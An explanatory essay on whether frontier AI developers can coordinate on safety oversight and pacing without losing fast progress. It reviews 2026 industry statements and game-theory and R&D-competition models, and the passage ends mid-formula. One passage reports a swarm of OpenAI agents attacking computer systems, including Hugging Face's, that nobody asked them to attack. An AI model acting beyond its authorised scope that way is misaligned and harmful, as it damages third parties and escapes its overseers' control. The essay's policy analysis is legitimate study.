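# Coordination instead of competition in technology development: can shared safety oversight sustain fast progress?

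## What it means to coordinate instead of compete

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, which compete to build the most capable AI models, endorsed slower development, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Any of them could in theory have slowed down alone, but their proposals depended on rivals joining in and, to some extent, on governments, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a three-step plan. Anthropic committed to one step by itself, while the other two need competitors and foreign states. Sam Altman of OpenAI was more willing to start without a new law, though he too spoke of working with the other companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from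 July, 1,386 employees of such companies wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

A developer that spends three months on safety tests releases its product three months later. If its rivals skip the tests, it may lose customers, investors and staff to them, and the world is not much safer, because the rivals' untested products are still released.

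Coordination here means any arrangement in which rival developers bind themselves, or let someone else bind them, on a matter each would otherwise decide alone. The ambitious hope is that coordination could replace rivalry as the driver of progress, while the more modest hope is that it removes the dangers of rivalry and rivalry still drives progress. People who argue about "cooperation" in AI often conflate the two, but evidence for the modest hope is not evidence for the ambitious one.

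### Frontier companies, self-improvement and escalation

A frontier AI company is one that develops the most capable AI models of its time. Companies can fall behind and newcomers can catch up, so an agreement that lists its parties by name may no longer cover all the frontier companies.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work of building their successors, so that each generation speeds up the next. A model writes code and runs experiments for the model that will replace it, and the replacement then does this work better. Amodei wrote that this had started across the industry and was the main reason AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. It can also make a lead grow. In an ordinary industry, a firm that is three months behind can hope to be no further behind a year later. With recursive self-improvement, the gap might grow to six months, or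 twelve. That makes coming second look worse and cheating on an agreement more tempting.

In mutual escalation, each side speeds up or arms itself in response to the other, leaving both less safe. The Cold War is the familiar example. ABC News reported that Amodei compared a limit on AI progress to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers, which reduced the possible destruction but still left each country its deterrent.

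A race to the bottom, in which competitors each cut safety because those who do not would fall behind, differs from escalation. Two developers can escalate by spending more on ever larger models without cutting their safety budgets. They can also cut safety to save money without developing any faster. The two problems tend to occur together, but a remedy for one does not necessarily fix the other.

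### Three forms of coordination

Suppose two pizza shops in one town advertise ever shorter delivery times. Their riders take corners too fast, and sometimes one ends up in hospital. The owners meet to do something about it.

The two shops could pay for one workshop, design a better scooter there, and both use the new design. In joint development like this, rivals pool money and staff in one project and share its results. The shops still compete on dough, prices and service, but neither can win any longer by having the better scooter.

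The two shops could keep buying their own scooters but agree to have one mechanic, who works for neither, test everyone's brakes. Shared safety oversight works the same way. Developers stay separate and keep competing, including on speed, but they accept common safety standards and a common or independent inspector, so that nobody gains by skimping on safety.

Or the shops could agree not to promise delivery in under 20 minutes. They would still compete on taste and price, and on delivery times down to that limit. This is pacing, which for AI means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

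In AI, joint development would mean a common laboratory or a commonly owned model. Proposals for shared safety oversight are more concrete. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a standards body that would test frontier models in areas relevant to national security. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Hassabis expected the industry to fund the new body so that it could attract good engineers and pay for large-scale testing.

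Firms can also share safety oversight without coordinating the pace of development. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is a minimal form of shared oversight, with no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*) and no limits on the pace of development.

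Pacing without oversight is harder to imagine, since somebody has to check the speed. Pacing also requires a limit to check against. Twenty minutes is a clear limit, and AI companies don't have one that clear. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman has taken his staff through three proposals the industry has discussed, and getting all the frontier developers to agree on a method will be even harder than pacing the technology.

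### Three meanings of fast progress

Amodei promised that under pacing, "Progress will still seem fast." Whether he is right depends on what is supposed to be fast.

One meaning is the rate at which capabilities rise, which is how much more the best model can do this year than last, whether or not anyone outside the company has used it. Recursive self-improvement directly affects this rate, and pacing aims to limit it.

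Progress can also mean the rate at which useful products reach people. Amodei's case for AI is mostly about this. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. A model that can design a drug doesn't help patients until the drug has been tested, manufactured and prescribed, and a faster model shortens only some of those steps.

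The last meaning of fast progress is the rate of progress after subtracting accidents and setbacks, rather than top speed. Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, told ABC News that people could judge AI as they judge airlines, which succeed by being on time and not crashing.

An example with invented numbers shows how net progress can differ from the other two. Suppose developers in an all-out race make 12 months' worth of progress each year, with a 20% yearly chance of an accident that sets the field back by 36 months. The expected loss is 0.20 × 36 = 7.2 months, so the expected net gain is 4.8 months. If they coordinate, make only 9 months' worth of progress, and cut the chance of an accident to 5%, the expected loss is 1.8 months and the expected net gain is 7.2, more than in the race. But if the accident sets the field back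 by only 6 months, racing yields the larger expected net gain, at 10.8 months compared with 8.7 under coordination.

So a good deal of the quarrel over pacing is really about how bad the accidents would be. The incident that alarmed Amodei was small in its effects. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems, among them those of the AI company Hugging Face, that nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone who thinks that far-fetched will put a small number where he puts a large one. (For an accident with no recovery at all, such as human extinction, the sum breaks down, because there is no later progress to subtract from.)

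Setbacks can also be political. Berkowitz points out that the companies called for restraint while legislators were looking for ways to crack down and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. A ban after a scare would slow development far more than a few months of testing.

Each form of coordination affects these three rates differently. Joint development might raise capabilities quickly because companies don't duplicate work, but deliver fewer products because they have no rival to beat to market. A safety inspection before release delays products but may do nothing to slow capabilities inside the company, where recursive self-improvement happens. This is presumably why Amodei wants outside evaluators to examine the training process as well as finished models. Pacing deliberately slows capabilities, but it might hardly affect products for a while if companies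 use the time to find uses for the models they already have.

In a post that Huamani quotes, Altman wrote that AI progress will stay rapid but that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough) have significant costs. He thinks these measures are well worth it.

### What people think rivalry does

Some people hold that competition produces progress and should be left alone. Jensen Huang, who runs chipmaker Nvidia, says market forces already make each company pace itself until its product is good enough to sell. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta says legal liability gives every developer enough reason to be careful. David Sacks, a former Trump official, has promoted the argument that an American slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up.

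Others hold that the danger of the technology comes from rivalry. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote in a personal comment under *Pacing the Frontier* that the world is in a deadly race that no actor is willing to leave on its own. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*.

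Others would keep rivalry over products but end it over safety. Hassabis's proposed standards body is one example, since companies would still compete for customers but take the same safety tests. This position appeals to people who want both speed and care, but it depends on whether safety can be separated from speed in practice. The two are easy to separate in a scooter, because good brakes are cheap and barely affect how fast it goes. But if safe AI takes much longer to build than unsafe AI, ending rivalry over safety also reduces rivalry over speed, and the compromise starts to resemble pacing.

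Amodei and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, want to use competition to improve safety. Amodei calls his version a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own firm's influence and gives no figures, and he grants in the same essay that the race to the bottom is "very real". Musk would give competitors a week or two to examine each other's new models, because he thinks rivals have a strong incentive to find faults.

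### Four tests for any arrangement

Any coordination arrangement has to keep people working hard, include the parties that matter, make sure someone notices breaches, and not be a cover for a cartel.

Effort is most obviously at risk in joint development. If both pizza shops get the new scooter no matter who designs it, each owner has a reason to send his second-best mechanic to the workshop. Pacing has a similar problem, because extra time only helps if somebody uses it. Amodei says this is why slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that researchers now need to study. He believes that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if it were spent on making models reliably do what people intend. An agreement to slow capabilities does not by itself make anyone spend the time that way.

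An agreement about frontier models can leave out small companies far from the frontier with little harm. Meta's participation matters more, but Zuckerberg has kept it out of the slowdown talks, although Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. China's participation matters even more. As Berkowitz quotes him, Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, since beyond that point projects that haven't slowed down pull ahead. If the American lead is shorter than a year, pacing among democracies cannot provide the extra year or two he wants. Getting that time would then depend on the global step, which he admits is hard.

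Defection is breaking an agreement to gain on those who keep it. Verification is how the parties check on each other, and the detection lag is the time between a defection and its discovery. AI companies train their models in data centers closed to outsiders, so rivals may not discover a defection until the model is released months later. If having a lead makes it easier to extend that lead, the defector may by then be too far ahead to catch, and punishment would come too late to matter. When Altman first hinted at a pact, Oreskovic observed that nobody had made clear how the parties would monitor one another. Amodei's answer is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. He cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Altman has said that OpenAI will also have embedded evaluators.

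A cartel is an agreement among competitors to limit what they supply, or to fix its price, at their customers' expense. An agreement not to promise delivery in under 20 minutes looks the same to outsiders whether the owners want to spare their riders or just want an easier life. Six days after the executives' statements, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, which it does not have to do if the agreement itself is the offense.

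This last test is also in tension with the two before it. To cover every important developer and catch every breach, the companies have to meet, tell each other how fast they plan to go, and open their training runs to inspection. Competition authorities have long treated such conversations between rivals as a warning sign.

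## Why rival developers cut back on safety

Suppose two developers are racing for a market worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each decides once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to run its safety tests in full or skip most of them. If both test, each has an even chance of winning and nothing goes wrong. If only one tests, the other wins 80% of the time. Each developer that skips the tests adds a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys the market for both. These invented numbers give the following expected payoffs.

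| | B tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 50, B 50 | A 16, B 64 |
| **A skips tests** | A 64, B 16 | A 32, B 32 |

If only one developer skips safety work, its expected payoff is 64 because it has an 80% chance of winning and an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. If both skip it, each wins half the time, but the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 64%, so each has an expected payoff of 32.

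If B tests, A gets 64 by skipping and 50 by testing. If B skips, A gets 32 by skipping and 16 by testing. So A skips testing no matter what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 32 each and a 36% chance of disaster, when they could have had 50 each and no disaster if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Two rival developers can both cut back on safety even if neither is greedy or stupid. A promise to run safety tests doesn't help by itself, because each developer gains by breaking it.

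### Racing to the precipice

Real developers can cut safety a little or a lot. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much they would cut, and many later authors have built on the model or challenged it.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution lowers its score, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The outcome for everyone then depends only on the winner's safety level. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

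The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution gains a team one point. If μ is 10, most teams differ in skill by more than one point, so cutting corners seldom changes who wins, whereas if μ is 0.1, the least careful team nearly always wins.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* is enmity, or how much a team dislikes a rival's victory. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

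In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. (The authors thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when people knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.) All teams then choose the same safety level *s*. Suppose one of them reduces its safety by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth *s* × *e*, since the AI works with probability *s* and the team values its own success *e* more than a rival's. The gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
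- The team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The cost is ε/*n*.

Teams keep trimming while the gain exceeds the cost, and stop where the two are equal:

*s* = μ/(*en*)

This holds when μ is less than *en*. Otherwise the teams choose full safety.

For two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, *s* = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner's AI works half the time, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had kept full safety, it would be 0.5. Like the two developers in the table, each team has an incentive to cut back on safety, but both are worse off when both do.

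If enmity falls to 0.5, the formula gives *s* = 1 and the danger disappears. If enmity stays at 1 but there are five teams, *s* drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With five teams, cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning by as much as before, but the team wins only one time in five, so it seldom faces the risk it has added.

### More rivals, and rivals who can see each other

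Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, both teams choose full safety if neither knows any capabilities. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both. In this last case, the leader's safety level *s* equals its lead divided by *e*. A leader that is a full point ahead therefore takes every precaution, but one that is a tenth of a point ahead keeps a safety level of just 0.1.

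This result is a problem for proposals to put inspectors inside every AI company, because inspection might show the companies how close the race is. But the result assumes that the better team always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners isn't worth the risk, and the race is safe whatever the teams know. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain in a summary of their work that public knowledge is most dangerous only when a small lead in capability nearly guarantees victory. In less decisive races, revealing capabilities is better than keeping them private, because a team that wrongly believes it is behind may take risks to catch up.

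If recursive self-improvement lets small leads grow, AI may be becoming a race in which an early lead decides the winner. Even then, it is doubtful that secrecy would make developers more careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and adjust their speed over time. Restraint is harder to sustain in this model when firms can hide their capabilities. Openness is dangerous mainly in races where developers choose only once and can't react to each other.

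Economists also disagree about how the number of rivals affects safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, side with Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing toward artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) even though they expect its arrival to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

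*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two rivals are the worst case, at least when winning is worth little compared with the harm a disaster would do. The least careful developer sets the level of danger for everybody, whether it wins or not. Loosening safety has a good chance of changing who wins when there are two developers but seldom does when there are ten, while the disaster would be just as bad for the developer that caused it. The case for merging AI companies to make the race safer therefore depends on a detail of the model. The case for reducing enmity is more robust, and a merger might also reduce enmity.

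Polborn also found that the player who most values winning determines how reckless everyone is. The others match that player's recklessness, even if they would have preferred more care, because holding back alone lowers their chance of winning without making the world any safer.

### Five ways to change the payoffs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, all of them then at OpenAI, asked what would make developers choose differently. Let *a* be a developer's payoff when both cooperate, *b* its payoff for cooperating alone, *c* for defecting alone and *d* when both defect. In the table these are 50, 16, 64 and 32. If the developer thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, then cooperating pays when

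*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Each of the five letters gives a factor that makes cooperation likelier:

- High trust: developers are more confident that others will cooperate (*p* is higher).
- Shared upside: mutual cooperation is worth more (*a* is higher).
- Low exposure: a developer that cooperates alone loses less (*b* is higher).
- Low advantage: a developer that exploits another's cooperation gains less (*c* is lower).
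- Shared downside: mutual defection is worse for everyone (*d* is lower).

In the original table, a developer does better by skipping the tests even if it is certain its rival will run them, so trust doesn't change its choice. If a regulator fines anyone who skips the tests 20 points, skipping is worth 44 when the rival tests and 12 when the rival also skips. Testing is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

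With a fine of 15, a developer gets 50 if both test and 49 if it alone skips testing. If both skip, each gets 17, compared with 16 for testing alone. Each developer therefore wants to do what the other does, and testing is the better choice if it thinks the other is more likely than not to test. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. In this situation, trust matters a great deal, as does anything that builds it, such as letting a rival see the test results.

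Fear of disaster can have the same effect as the fine. If each developer that skipped its tests added a 50% chance of disaster instead of 20%, skipping alone would yield 40, and the table would again be a stag hunt. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* applies this argument to the choice of whether to build superhuman AI at all. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt at a 10% chance of disaster, and the essay cites estimates of 10% or more from both Amodei and Musk. Fudenberg and Koh found a similar pattern with firms that adjust over time. Only racing is stable when danger is low, both racing and pacing are stable in a middle range, and only pacing is stable when danger is high.

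So agreement is hardest when developers think the danger is modest, whether or not they are right. When two developers disagree about the odds of disaster, one sees a stag hunt and wants reassurance that its rival will cooperate, while the rival sees a prisoner's dilemma and wants to win.

This doesn't happen with medicines, even though coming first is also worth a fortune there. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers already make unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, many of the people it might harm are not its customers, and no company can pay damages larger than everything it owns. Because of that limit on damages, liability is weakest for the worst accidents, which is a problem for Zuckerberg's view that legal liability gives developers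 enough reason to be careful.

Askell and colleagues think that a game in which developers choose only once makes cooperation on safety look harder than it is, because real developers deal with each other repeatedly and can retaliate.

### Spending safety on performance

Shared safety oversight would probably spread knowledge as well as rules. An inspector who saw a good test at one company could ask for it at the others. But a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three co-authors shows how spreading safety knowledge can fail to improve safety. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model (SPT stands for safety-performance tradeoff).

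At any given state of knowledge, a developer can get more performance by accepting less safety. Suppose it chooses a performance of 100 with a 10% risk of disaster. Then someone publishes a technique that halves the risk at every level of performance. The developer could keep its performance at 100 and run a 5% risk, or raise it to, say, 130, where the risk is 10% again. It was already willing to run a 10% risk to keep up with its rival, and the rival now has the technique too. Both go to 130, so neither gains on the other and the risk of disaster is the same as before.

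Developers may take more risks when safety measures improve. This is called risk compensation, and it also happens with seat belts and bicycle helmets. For example, if two competing pizza shops fit better brakes to their delivery bikes, the riders may take corners faster. The extra risk usually offsets only part of the safety gain, but competition can make developers take enough risk to offset all of it.

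In some versions of the model, developers cut back on safety by more than safety research improves it, so total risk rises. Modeling Cooperation calls this highly unlikely in practice, because it requires a safety technique that works equally well at all levels of performance and a particular formula for who wins. The more realistic concern is that cutbacks may offset much of the benefit of safety research, not that the research generally backfires.

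How much of a safety gain is lost to greater risk-taking depends on how careful the developers already were. A company that is already getting all the performance it can cannot respond by pushing performance further, so the risk falls. A moderately careful company has been holding performance back, and it can now hold back less. Surprisingly, a small safety discovery may therefore do more good among reckless companies than among fairly careful ones.

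*Notes on risk compensation* points out that if other people add safety work after a lab has fixed its plans, none of the benefit is lost. But labs and outside researchers keep reacting to one another, so this only partly describes real life. Fudenberg and Koh find an effect in the other direction in their model, where faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, although it never rules out racing altogether.

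The effect of shared oversight depends heavily on what the inspector enforces. If the inspector only requires the new technique, both developers can comply and still raise performance to 130, whereas a 5% cap on risk would keep them at 100. The cap is much better, but somebody has to measure the risk, and Askell and colleagues warn that this may be extremely difficult even for people who understand the technical details. A strict cap also amounts to pacing, since it holds back performance until safety catches up.

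*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies racing through the period in which AI takes over AI research. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if they go at full speed. Forcing each company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, cuts the chance to 53.6%. A common limit on the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable, set at the level that is best for the three companies jointly, cuts it to 4.1%, but the period then lasts 69 months instead of 18.

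The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the whole calibration is illustrative. The gap also depends heavily on how much researchers learn about safety in each extra month. If they learned nothing, delay would do far less good and could even add danger by lengthening the time people live with risky models. But the reason for the gap doesn't depend on the exact figures. Safety spending reduces the harm that speed does without reducing what each company gains from speed.

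### Can firms race to the top?

Amodei's race to the top is an attempt to change what companies gain. In it, companies copy a rival's good practices to avoid losing recruits to it. He sometimes sees similar pressure from customers and the media, and he says other companies could adopt the safety techniques a careful company publishes. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says people underestimate it because it is mostly implicit and decentralized.

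The argument works in principle. Suppose staff and customers move 20 points' worth of business from a careless developer to a careful one. A developer that skips tests while its rival tests then gets 44 points instead of 64, and one that tests while its rival skips them gets 36 instead of 16. Testing is now the better choice whatever the rival does, without any regulator or agreement. With these payoffs, any shift above 16 points is enough.

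It is much less clear that the actual shift is that large, or that it depends on how safe a company actually is. Amodei's argument is strongest for recruits, because AI researchers can judge a lab's practices better than customers can, and good researchers are scarce enough that losing some of them hurts a lab. But even recruits see mainly what a company publishes or promises. Companies therefore have the most reason to match practices that are visible and easy to adopt. A demanding precaution that outsiders can't see, such as three more months of testing on an internal model, does little for a company's reputation and takes a lot of time.

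There is little evidence so far that the race to the top works. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. Testing this fairly would require knowing what rivals would have done without Anthropic's example. Anthropic's own conduct also provides evidence against him. According to Frontier Voices' *Competition*, the company dropped the core pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules, in February 2026. If the company most identified with the race to the top loosens its promises, the pressure to raise safety standards can't be overwhelming.

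Amodei also acknowledges that a company does more to raise other companies' safety standards when it leads, but that by leading it speeds up the whole field. In his September essay, he argued for common standards and limits on pace, which would hardly be necessary if competition over safety were enough.

One company's restraint might also slow its rivals, even if no customer or recruit cares about it. According to a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that UChicago News describes, if a company can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals have less to fear and should slow down too. Gan also finds that rivals slow down in response, but only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all companies. The race to the top therefore looks like a poor replacement for coordination, though a useful supplement.

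### What if coming first isn't worth much?

Nearly all these models assume a large prize for coming first. Askell and colleagues admit this may be wrong. In many industries, latecomers have done better than the pioneer because they could learn from its mistakes and copy its research.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it for another period. A strong first-mover advantage leads them to release too early. But if a release shows everyone whether the technology is safe, and private testing is imprecise, each firm may be too cautious and wait for the other to release first. When the risk is high enough, neither releases early, and competition makes no difference.

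Some safety measures do not slow development, contrary to the models' second assumption. An AI system that does what its users ask is both safer and easier to sell, so companies will fund that kind of safety without any agreement. The models apply to measures that do slow development, such as long tests and delayed releases, and nobody has a good estimate of how large a share these are.

The models also assume that companies calculate their choices from fixed payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who favor racing overestimate what the winner gets and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The opening table can't show this last effect because both developers choose at once, so neither can respond to the other's choice.

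In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race over at least five rounds. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

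The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, they found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had done so. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was less certain, and its statistical significance depended on whether the analysis accounted for a player's first choice.

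So people do seem to cut corners when a rival does. But each player in this experiment risked only their own winnings. In the models of the AI race, one developer's carelessness can ruin everybody, and the experiment did not test whether that shared risk makes people more or less careful.

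## What rivalry adds to speed, and when joint research can replace it

The rivalry that may make developers careless may also be why they work so fast. If the frontier AI companies stopped racing and did their research together, the world would lose the extra effort that competition prompts, but it would save what the companies now spend on solving the same problems separately. Economists have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly in other industries.

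### Racing for a patent

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modeled firms competing for a reward that goes only to the first to introduce an invention. No firm knows when its research will succeed, but spending more makes success more likely at any given moment.

Suppose a laboratory costs 15 to set up and needs five years on average to find a certain drug, with the same chance of success each month. With two independent laboratories, the average time until one of them finds the drug is 30 months. With three it is 20 months, and with six it is 10. If the patent is worth 100, a sixth laboratory enters the race because its one-in-six chance of winning is worth about 17, which is more than the setup cost, but a seventh stays out because its chance would be worth only about 14.

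The race halves the wait compared with three laboratories, but the extra laboratories cost more than the time they save is worth. If the public gains 20 for each year the drug arrives earlier, the third laboratory saves 10 months, worth about 17, which is slightly more than its cost of 15. The sixth also costs 15 but saves only two months, worth about 3. Three laboratories would be best for the public, but six enter because a newcomer gains its chance of winning mostly by reducing the chances of firms already in the race. Loury found that free entry brings in too many firms when research has increasing returns at first, for example because a laboratory has to be built before it can find anything.

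Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, showed that some of Loury's other results depend on how firms pay for research. In Loury's model, firms commit their research budgets at the start, and each spends less when it has more rivals, although the invention still arrives sooner because more firms are looking for it. In Lee and Wilde's model, firms pay as they go until one of them wins, and each spends more when it has more rivals. AI companies do some of both, since they pay researchers monthly but commit to data centers years ahead.

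In both models, past research has no effect on a firm's chance of success today, so no firm can pull ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* examines races in which firms can build a lead. In these races, a follower gives up unless it has some way to jump past the leader, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. If recursive self-improvement makes leads grow, rivalry in AI may therefore stop adding much speed once one company is clearly in front.

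Rival firms duplicate research, but they also learn from each other's inventions. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, report that most empirical studies find this benefit to be larger than the waste from duplication, so that companies do too little research rather than too much. This is an argument for continued competition in ordinary industries. It is weaker for a technology that might cause a disaster, because a disaster would also harm people outside the competing firms.

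### Too little competition and too much

In a patent race, firms compete to be first with a new product. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied how the intensity of competition between firms that already sell products affects innovation.

Suppose two equally advanced firms earn 10 each if competition is mild and 2 each if it is fierce. A firm that gets one step ahead earns 15, and the firm behind it earns 1, however fierce the competition. For two firms that are level, getting ahead is worth an extra 5 under mild competition and an extra 13 under fierce competition, so fierce competition gives them more reason to innovate. But for a firm that is behind, catching up is worth an extra 9 under mild competition and only 1 under fierce competition, so fierce competition may discourage it from trying.

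Competition also changes how often firms are neck and neck. When competition is weak, neck-and-neck firms have little reason to innovate and laggards have good reason to catch up, so most industries are neck and neck and a bit more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead and the laggard is discouraged from catching up, so still more competition slows innovation. As competition increases, innovation should therefore rise and then fall, forming an upside-down U.

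Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries. They counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and measured competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation peaked where margins were about 5%, near the middle of the sample. Because successful innovation can itself change a firm's margins, they also used changes in competition that came from government policy (the Thatcher privatizations, the European single market and the rulings of Britain's competition authority) and found much the same curve.

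Later studies disagree about the shape. According to Griffith and Van Reenen's review, Hashmi found that innovation fell as competition rose in American data, while Beneito, Rochina-Barrachina and Sanchis found that it rose in Spanish data. Correa argued that the original curve came from a break in 1982, when the United States set up a new appeals court that handles patents. He found a positive relationship before the break and none after it. Griffith and Van Reenen think that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well", but that the relationship is on average more positive than negative. (Griffith was also one of the authors of the 2005 study.)

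Evidence from competition policy is mixed too. Innovation increased after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T. But Kang examined all prosecuted American cartels and found more innovation while they were operating, which Kang attributed to firms having more money for research.

Frontier AI companies are close to each other in capability, and the incentive to get ahead of a rival should be strongest when competitors are close. So I would expect research to slow if they stopped competing, at least at first. We can't use the curve to estimate by how much, because its scale is based on profit margins, and a company that spends more than it earns in order to grow can't be placed on it.

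### Sharing research but not customers

Instead of racing or merging, competing firms can form a research joint venture, in which they do some research together but sell separately. Whether this adds to research depends largely on the spillover, the share of one developer's research gains that reaches its rivals without payment. The spillover is large if one pizza shop can copy most of the other's new scooter by looking at it in the street, and small if the improvement is hidden inside the motor.

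d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out the effect for two identical firms. The price of their product is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the total amount they sell. Each unit costs firm 1

*A* − *x*₁ − β*x*₂

to make, where *x*₁ is its own research, *x*₂ is its rival's, and β is the spillover, between 0 and 1. Research costs γ*x*²/2, so each extra unit of it costs more than the last.

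The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Once the research is done, firm 1 does best to produce

*q*₁ = [(*a* − *A*) + (2 − β)*x*₁ + (2β − 1)*x*₂] / 3*b*

and its profit before research costs is *bq*₁². The part that matters most is (2β − 1)*x*₂. A rival's research lowers firm 1's costs through the spillover, but it also makes the rival a stronger competitor. When β is below one half, 2β − 1 is negative and the rival's research hurts firm 1. When β is above one half, it helps.

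A firm that decides alone ignores its effect on the other firm. It adds research until the cost of one more unit equals what that unit earns it:

γ*x* = ⅔(2 − β)*q*

If the two firms set their research budgets together to maximize their joint profit, they also count the effect on each other. That adds 2β − 1 to 2 − β, which makes 1 + β:

γ*x* = ⅔(1 + β)*q*

The two conditions are the same when β is exactly one half. Below that, cooperation reduces research, because each firm spares the other some harm. Above it, cooperation increases research. Solving for *x* gives the amount per firm:

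- Rivals: *x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
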